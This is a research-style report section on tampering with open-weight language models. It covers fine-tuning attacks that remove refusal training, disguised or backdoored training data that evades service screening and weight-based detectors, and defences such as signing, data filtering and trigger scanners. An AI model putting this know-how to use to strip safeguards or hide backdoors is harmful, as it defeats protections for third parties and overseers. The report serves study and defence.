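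Llama 2's developers used about 100,000 examples for its safety training, a thousand times as many as the attack did. When the attack used only 50 examples, the larger of the two Llama models still broke the rules 93% of the time. The models also kept their other abilities. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most one percentage point, and some rose. Although all 100 examples were in English, the altered Llama model also answered harmful questions in Chinese and French more than 90% of the time.

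A simplified account of refusal helps to explain why so few examples were enough. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where s is a score that safety training has raised. An attacker who trains the model to answer such requests minimises the loss −log(1 − p), and the gradient of this loss with respect to s is p. If the model refuses 98% of the time, the gradient is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, so each example pushes s down at almost full strength. Clean fine-tuning may never activate the weights behind a backdoor, but every harmful request in the attacker's data activates the weights behind refusals.

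The models in *Shadow Alignment* date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion weights, but newer models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of alteration. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

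The limit on lost knowledge matters because an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to help much. Taking the best of about 360 attempts on each model favours the attacker, but this is realistic for a private copy, because its owner can try as often as they like and nobody else can see the failures.

### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The danger of a model that never refuses depends on how useful its answers are. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) altered it to find out how much an attacker could gain, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Training the model only to stop refusing brought its refusal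 rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% and preserved its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of free-response questions, the original model scored about 0% because it declined to answer, and the altered model scored above the human expert baseline. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an already available open-weight model.

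The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach "High" capability. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI released the weights after this review.

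OpenAI was judging its own product, but one choice in the comparison made the release look riskier. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Their measure of what gpt-oss itself can do after harmful training is less certain. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were basic, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model.

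The result also applies only to gpt-oss, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each went only slightly beyond the last. Comparing each new model with the previous one would not reveal this, so developers also need a fixed limit.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. The Chinese developer Z.AI took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote. Staged release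 gives a developer time to reconsider, but anyone can alter the weights once they are public.

### Whether altering one's own copy is an attack

Many people modify open-weight models for ordinary reasons. Tse and colleagues mention adapting a model to a language that large developers neglect or to specialised professional work, and running it locally to keep sensitive data on the premises. Security teams can adapt a model to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems.

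There can also be good reasons to remove refusals. Researchers need a model that doesn't refuse if they want to measure its capabilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The search company Perplexity published R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Wallace and colleagues list it as an "uncensored" model alongside versions with refusals removed more generally, so readers can't infer much about a model's purpose from that label.

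Those who object to the word "attack" can point out that the owner of a copy usually has permission to change it, that no other copy changes, and that nobody is harmed until someone misuses the answers. On this view, only the fraud is wrong. Others can reply that the model's refusals protect people who have no say in what the owner does, and that someone who removes them to plan a fraud has already taken a step towards committing it.

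The disagreement is mainly about whether an attack depends on its purpose. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes these users as having "malicious intentions", so purpose is part of its definition. Under that definition, if two people produced identical weights, one for research and one for fraud, only the second would be an attacker. This is reasonable for assigning blame, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because the developer can't know why each person downloads the weights and has to consider what the worst of them could do.

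A definition based on purpose also leaves out accidents. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. A company might train a model on its customer-service records and, without noticing, make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. Nobody has attacked the model, but the company's customers face some of the same risks. Hossain and colleagues use "tampering" for both the malicious and the accidental case, which suits their work because they measure how a change affects the model, regardless of why it was made.

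A company that changes a model can guard against accidents by testing it again afterward. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties don't automatically carry over to derived models. It proposes a checklist that includes comparing the new version's safety with that of the model it came from. The checklist may help an honest company, but a malicious user has no reason to fill it in.

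### Republished models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models also takes substantial computing power, so fewer people can alter them. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

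People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. When the publisher of such a model advertises the change, the people who download it get what they expected, and the risk is to others.

The clearest documented harm involves image generators. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and other sources that Casper and colleagues cite. They also cite research that found language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Both are real misuse, but the number of altered models does not measure how often people misuse them. Hubs such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

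A publisher can also hide an alteration, making the people who download the model among the victims. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 with PoisonGPT. The company used ROME, the method for editing a single stored fact, to make the open-weight model GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the group that developed GPT-J. The model answered questions on other subjects much as before.

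PoisonGPT was a security company's warning, not a criminal's attempt to deceive users. The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded to Hugging Face and the very small weight changes that Tanveer made to Phi-2 were also demonstrations. These experiments show that a stranger can produce and distribute a covertly altered model, but not how often anyone has done so with harmful intent. A well-hidden backdoor might never be discovered, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

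Covert changes could also be easy to hide in openly altered models. Someone who downloads an "uncensored" model expects its weights to differ from the developer's, so a difference alone isn't suspicious. The publisher could add a backdoor during the same fine-tuning that removes the refusals.

Developers can do little about either kind of republished model. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version for everyone. It can't do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

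### Altering a hosted model through its fine-tuning service

A customer of a fine-tuning service sends the host a set of training examples, D. If θ stands for the model's original weights, the host computes

θ′ = Train(θ, D)

and lets the customer send inputs to f(x; A, θ′). The customer chooses D and perhaps a few settings but sees neither θ nor θ′. The host calculates all the gradients, so the customer doesn't need to know the weights in order to change them.

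This gives the customer write access without read access. The customer can influence the model's behaviour by choosing examples, but can't edit the model directly or copy the altered weights to another computer. The host can also delete θ′ at any time.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even this limited access was enough to undo safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that their attack worked on the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on the open-weight Llama 2. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result contradicts the claim in Yang and colleagues' survey that model-change attacks can't reach closed models. Several of the later tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite also used fine-tuning services.

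*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this evidence to argue against restricting the release of open weights, on the grounds that if users can also remove the safety training from closed models, restrictions leave the underlying weakness in place. The evidence supports the claim that keeping weights secret isn't enough to protect safety training. But the host of a closed model can examine the training data, test the altered model before making it available, filter its answers and close the customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things to a copy on somebody else's computer.

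### Tamper-resistant training

Ordinary safety training looks for weights that make a model refuse harmful requests now. Tamper-resistant training looks for weights that will still make it refuse after an attacker has fine-tuned it. One way of doing this is to simulate attacks during training:

θ* = arg min over θ of [ L_useful(θ) + λ × mean over a of L_refuse(a(θ)) ]

Here a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack a. L_useful is the loss on ordinary tasks, L_refuse is high when the attacked model answers harmful requests, and λ balances the two. If λ is too small, attacks succeed easily, and if it is too large, the model becomes less useful.

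The formula protects only against attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and a real attacker can choose others. According to Casper and colleagues, each method of this kind has trained models against only a narrow class of attacks. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But when other teams tested the best available defences, the protection lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Some methods lasted longer, but they tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

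*TamperBench* supports the same conclusion. Five of its 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including one produced by simulating attacks. For each of the five, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 without much loss of general knowledge. Hossain and colleagues used weights published by the researchers who had developed each defence, so faulty reconstruction can't explain the poor results.

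Counting training steps can also make a defence look more secure than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack on an undefended model costs 10 cents, a defence that makes it 100 times as expensive raises the cost to $10, which would deter almost nobody. The attacker also has to obtain suitable training data, but it isn't known whether this is a serious obstacle.

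Unlearning, a related approach, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. Tse and colleagues report that some methods only hid the knowledge, and that attackers recovered it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Since those examples did not contain the knowledge, it must still have been in the weights.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the effort an attack takes. A large increase could still be worthwhile, but current methods have not achieved one in independent tests.

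### Filtering the pre-training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing can't then uncover that material. An attacker would need to find the missing information and teach it to the model, which is harder than collecting examples of a model complying with requests.

Filtering training data has produced more encouraging results than tamper-resistant training. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues agree that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Some of them also worked on one of the main studies supporting filtering, so independent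 tests would be especially useful.

Results from gpt-oss seem to contradict these findings, but they mainly test the effect of halving the data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training data by about half, and had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to know less biology, but after they removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally well on biology tests. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. However, a model can learn a fact from 250 documents about as well as from 500, so the result provides little evidence about a filter that removes nearly all the relevant documents.

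Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data without losing harmless ones is difficult in practice. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous documents but also removes 1% of harmless ones. For every dangerous document it removes, it discards about ten harmless ones. One filtering system that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. A developer who finds out after months of pre-training that the filter missed something may have to start again.

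How well filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues find that the evidence for filtering is strongest when it removes whole technical subjects. It works less well for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language or complying with harmful requests, because these don't require specialised facts. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate harmful knowledge from closely related useful knowledge. In cybersecurity, for example, understanding a software flaw helps both an attacker and the person repairing it.

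Filtering also can't prevent a user from giving the model the missing information. In one study, a model that had learned little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant text. This matters more as models become able to search the web. A model without the background knowledge may still be less useful to an attacker, since experts usually search more effectively than beginners. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

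### Screening by fine-tuning services

A host can check a customer's training examples before using them, which should stop a customer who openly submits 100 harmful questions with answers. But Hossain and colleagues describe ways to evade these checks, such as mixing a small proportion of harmful examples with ordinary ones or using data that teaches the model a backdoor. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised data as an unsolved problem.

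False alarms make screening harder. Suppose an honest customer submits 10,000 examples, and the screening system wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000. The system will flag about ten examples, so a host that rejected every job with a flagged example would turn away nearly all customers with datasets of this size. If the host tolerates ten flagged examples, a malicious customer could include a few harmful ones. The host could remove all flagged examples and train on the rest, but this wouldn't catch disguised data, and fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken the model's refusals.

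For this reason, the host also needs to test the altered model. If a model that refused 98% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning refuses only 60% afterwards, the host can decline to make it available, whatever the training data looked like. Testing catches a general loss of refusals, including an accidental one, but it can miss a backdoor because the model may still refuse every harmful request that lacks the trigger.

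A host can also change the training itself, for example by adding safety examples to the customer's data, or repair the altered model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that these measures require control of the fine-tuning process, so they suit commercial services but not open-weight models. Another defence is to filter the model's inputs and outputs while the customer is using it. Fine-tuning the model does not change these filters, so they can still block harmful answers that the customer has trained it to give.

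Such filters can miss things, and closely monitoring every customer is costly and intrusive. But a host can combine several imperfect checks and correct them when they fail. With an open-weight model, the developer has to build all its protection into the weights before release.

### When a modifier counts as a provider in EU law

Someone who alters and republishes a model is its provider in practice, but not necessarily in law. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when these duties also apply to anyone who modifies another provider's model.

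Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, not for the whole model.

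The indicative test is a poor guide to whether someone has removed a model's safety training. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. The attack in *Shadow Alignment* used 100 examples, which came to fewer than a million tokens even counting repeated passes. Training takes roughly the same amount of computation per token in both cases, so the attack used less than a two-millionth of the original computation. Under the test, the attacker would not become a provider, even after publishing the altered model for thousands of others to use.

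A low computation threshold would impose the same paperwork on a small company that adapts a model to a regional language as on someone who removes its safeguards. Computation is easy to measure but doesn't distinguish between the two. Comparing the model's refusals before and after the change would measure the risk more directly, though regulators would have to decide which refusals matter and who should run the test.

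The guidelines concern the duties of model providers and don't make harmful uses lawful. Someone who commits fraud with an altered model is still guilty of fraud, even if altering it took little computation.

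## How an altered model can be recognised

A backdoored model usually gives normal answers to ordinary questions, so users need another way to check whether somebody has altered it. Some users have a trusted copy of the original model, others have only the suspect model's files, and customers of a host have only the model's answers. The checks are less reliable when the user has less to work with.

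### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check is to compare the hash, or fingerprint, of the suspect file with that of the original. Changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different hash, so this check would detect even Tanveer's tiny edit to Phi-2.

A hash check is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected hash. An attacker who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash published beside it, so Tanveer warns that a hash from the same untrusted source as the file shows only that the two match. A digital signature on the hash solves this problem, because an attacker can't forge one without the developer's private key.

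A published model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and the settings. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signature for the whole collection. The developer calculates a hash H for each file F, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the list:

M = (H(F₁), H(F₂), …, H(Fₙ)), S = Sign(private key, M)

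According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, each entry in the manifest records a file's hash and where the file belongs. The user checks the signature with the public key, recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with those in the manifest. Because the manifest covers more than the weights, this check also reveals an altered chat template.

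A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. A provider that plants a backdoor can sign the result, and a developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign in good faith. An insider can alter the model after training but before publication, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at release. An impostor can also sign with their own key, so the company that uploaded PoisonGPT under a lookalike name could have given it a valid signature.

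Developers can sign other claims, such as which data they used or how the model scored on a test. The signature ties the claim to the developer but doesn't make it true. If a user later discovers that the claim is false, they know which developer to stop trusting.

### How widely developers sign models

Standard tools for signing models are recent. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that signs and verifies models of any size or format. That June, the same group published a common format for the signatures, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The chipmaker Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

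The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which runs the project, reports that it has integrated the format into Nvidia's catalogue and Google's model hub Kaggle. It also worked with Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Developers then don't have to sign models themselves, but the files are protected only once they are uploaded.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main model hubs. The safeguards it listed for Hugging Face were scans for malware, dangerous code and leaked passwords, but not signature checks.

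The original developer's signature also can't be used to verify a converted model. A quantised copy, for example, has different weights and therefore a different hash. The person who made the copy has to sign it, and the user has to decide whether to trust that person.

### Comparing the weights

A hash reveals that two files differ but not where. A defender with the original weights θ can find out by subtracting them from the suspect weights θ′:

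Δθ = θ′ − θ

In the spam filter with a trigger input, the original weights (w₁, w₂, w₃, b) were (2, −1, 0, −1) and the altered ones were (2, −1, −10, −1). The difference is (0, 0, −10, 0), which shows that the third input is the trigger. If the attacker had fine-tuned the whole filter, all four numbers would probably have changed. In a model with billions of weights, the defender needs a rule for deciding which changes are unusual.

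Tanveer compared three altered versions of a Llama model with the original. The table shows how many standard deviations separated the most unusual row of weights from the rest, and how many of the model's weight arrays had changed.

| Alteration | Most unusual row | Arrays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited directly into the weights | 20.43 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 14.64 | 196 |
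| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.08 | 196 |

The comparison flagged all three altered models. The harmless version had changed as many arrays as the poisoned one, and its most unusual row stood out almost as much (14.08 against 14.64), although it had trained on only half as many examples. With only one model of each kind, that gap means very little. The direct edit looks different because it changed only three arrays, but many honest developers also fine-tune only a few layers.

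How much a difference from the original model matters depends on what the supplier claims. If the supplier offers an exact copy, any difference is a reason to reject the file. A version fine-tuned for legal work, for example, should have different weights, so the defender still has to work out what the changes do.

### Reading a trigger from the changed weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes how to look for the backdoor trigger in the difference between the suspect model's weights and the original's. The defender never runs the suspect model, but needs the original model and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of it.

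The method relies on the idea that a model trained to react to a particular token must have changed how it processes that token. Let ΔW be the change in one of the model's weight matrices, and let xₖ be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that matrix. The size of the change for that token is

s(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

The tokens with the highest values of s are not necessarily suspicious, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. When Khilar compared two unrelated harmless versions, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts the average score for that token among harmless versions, μ(k), and divides by the standard deviation, d(k):

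z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

Suppose one token scores 50, but its average among harmless versions is 48 with a standard deviation of 4, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores 12, but its average is 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 16 and it is much more suspicious. The method calculates z at several places in the model, keeps each token's highest value and reports the token with the highest of these.

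In tests on two small language models, that token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, out of about 50,000 possible tokens. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before designing these triggers, so it wasn't tuned to them. However, the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, so the tests were less varied than if each model had its own.

The method failed against attackers who had prepared for it. In one test, it identified no trigger token in any of 16 models, 12 of which still had a working backdoor. In another, it identified none in either of two models, and the attacker's preparation had not reduced attack success rate or clean accuracy. Publishing a detection method helps attackers prepare, so results against ordinary backdoors probably overstate how well it will work once it is widely used.

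The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. An early version of this test wrongly flagged two of six harmless models, which Khilar had trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. But the method doesn't identify the weights that need repair. When Khilar restored all the weights it had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

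None of the tested models had more than half a billion weights, and all had learned the same artificial task. Detection may be much harder in larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

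Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, reached a similar conclusion after a research programme that the US intelligence agencies began in 2020. Analysing the weights worked best on small models for which the defender had reference models, and much less well on large, complex ones.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If there is no clean original, the defender can instead search for an input that activates the backdoor. Wang and colleagues developed an influential method of this kind, Neural Cleanse, for image classifiers in 2019. For each label yₜ, it searches for the smallest patch p that makes the model give that label to almost any image:

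min over p of [ mean L(f(xₚ; A, θ′), yₜ) + λ × size of p ]

Here xₚ is the image x with the patch added, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Making an ordinary classifier assign every image to a given class takes a large patch, but with a backdoor, a small patch can be enough. Suppose the smallest patches that make a classifier label all road signs as "stop", "warning" and "speed limit" cover 900, 850 and 30 pixels respectively. The 30-pixel patch is suspiciously small, and it may resemble the attacker's sticker.

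Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in their programme, though it needs a lot of computation. They also found that models can develop shortcuts similar to triggers without an attacker. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn to label grassy pictures as cows. Trigger reconstruction can find this shortcut too, and an attacker could exploit it. A reconstructed trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it.

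Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and the defender usually doesn't know what output to look for either.

### Scanners for language models

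Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft shorten the search for a trigger by making the model reproduce its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 combinations of decoding settings. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests each as a possible trigger.

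A real trigger leaves several signs. The model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise produce. The output also becomes more predictable, which researchers measure by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible output. If two answers are equally likely, H is 1. If the trigger makes one of them 99% likely, H falls to about 0.08. The scanner combines these signs into one score. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

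The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, according to Khilar. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

The method also depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the underlying idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that triggers based on meaning are harder to recover, although the paper did not test the full scanner, which uses more varied decoding settings.

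Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of this kind, assuming that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods identified the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model until it can output its own trigger. This method requires the defender to train the suspect model, which takes more work than scanning it.

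### False alarms

A scanner that catches most backdoors can still be of little use if it also flags clean models. Tanveer tested one scanner on 22 models. It looks for unusual tokens that make a model write a request for an action, such as running a program, and it can work without the original weights.

| Actual state of the model | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
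| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If a company rejected only the models in the "backdoored" column, it would catch four out of five altered models and reject no clean ones. If it also rejected the "suspicious" models, it would have none left to use. The scanner rated the clean models "suspicious" because rare tokens produce odd behaviour in them too, and it leaves such cases for a person to review. Tanveer also adjusted the scanner's rules while working with these models, so the scanner would probably do worse on new ones.

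When altered models are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 80% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag 8 altered models and about 500 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 63 is real. The share of altered models on real hubs is unknown. If it is lower than in this example, an even smaller fraction of alarms would be real.

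If a second scanner with the same error rates checked the flagged models, about 6 altered and 25 clean models would still be flagged. This assumes that the scanners' errors are unrelated, but an unusual, harmless fine-tune could easily set off both. For half of the first scanner's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Researchers would need to test about 3,700 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, far more than the 13 and 17 tested in these studies.

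### Safe file formats

Some checks on model files look for malware rather than backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) draws this distinction and recommends ordinary malware scanning for code that runs when somebody loads a model. Pickle and related formats allow such code, and *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites an estimate that about 55% of models on Hugging Face used them.

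Safer formats store only numbers. The best known is Safetensors, which Hugging Face has offered to the foundation behind PyTorch, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The user still has to get the code for the model's architecture separately. Digregorio and colleagues point out that if this code comes from a stranger, it carries the risk that the model file no longer does.

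Other formats are meant to be safe and to store a complete model in a single file. Digregorio and colleagues examined two of them, from the software libraries Keras and Skops, and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code on the user's computer. The formats describe the model as structured text instead of storing code directly, but the software turns that text back into working code, and it did not check the text strictly enough. The developers have since fixed all six flaws, though many people still download older versions of Keras.

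The researchers then uploaded a demonstration file for each flaw to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. The hub labelled two of the six files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. The scanners also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

Labels such as "safe mode" influence how much users trust a model. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models two versions of the same Keras code, with the library's safe mode off in one and on in the other. With safe mode on, their average comfort with loading a stranger's model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The survey was small and recruited partly through social media, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Google's security team, however, told the researchers that it didn't consider safe mode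 reliable enough to serve as a security boundary.

Even a perfectly safe format offers no protection against a backdoor in the weights.

### Checks that use only queries

A host's customer can ask the model the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers, or use the statistical identity tests described earlier. Neither method is likely to reveal a rare trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers, so a billion queries would cover only 40% of them. For backdoors that check a digital signature, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible number of queries is enough to detect them.

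Ordinary backdoors can sometimes be activated by only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers on three models. In the smallest, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The other two models responded less readily to fragments.

A customer could also look for memorised text in the model's answers. Tanveer generated 39 texts from a model trained on poisoned data, and 31 contained the phrase the attacker had taught it to produce, though none contained the trigger. Tanveer knew which phrase to look for, but a customer would have to notice that it was out of place. The same test on a model with a directly edited backdoor found neither the phrase nor the trigger. This makes sense, because direct editing doesn't train the model on a set of poisoned examples to memorise.

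Customers can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. If a model's output can start programs or make payments, the surrounding software can require a person's approval first. A request caused by the backdoor would still need that approval, whatever the trigger.

### Matching the check to the attacker

Signatures can detect changes made to a model after an honest developer has signed it. To detect earlier changes, including any made by the developer, the defender has to examine the model's behaviour or weights, and the results are much less certain.

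| Attacker | Most suitable check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who uploads an altered copy of a known model | The developer's signature on all the files | The user may accept an impostor's signature |
| Insider at the developer | Signatures after training and at release | The insider may control the signing |
| Publisher of a fine-tuned model | Weight comparison, then a search for the trigger | Harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights |
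| Cloud trainer or original developer | Trigger reconstruction, or repeating part of the training elsewhere | Some backdoors are provably undetectable |
| Outsider who poisons training data | A scan for memorised examples | The trigger may be a topic, not a fixed phrase |
| Supplier who alters the architecture | Loading the weights into trusted code | The weights may contain a backdoor too |
| Host that substitutes another model | Repeated statistical tests of the answers | The host may substitute it for only a few requests |

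None of these checks stops a user from removing the safety training from a private copy, because only that user can run them on it.
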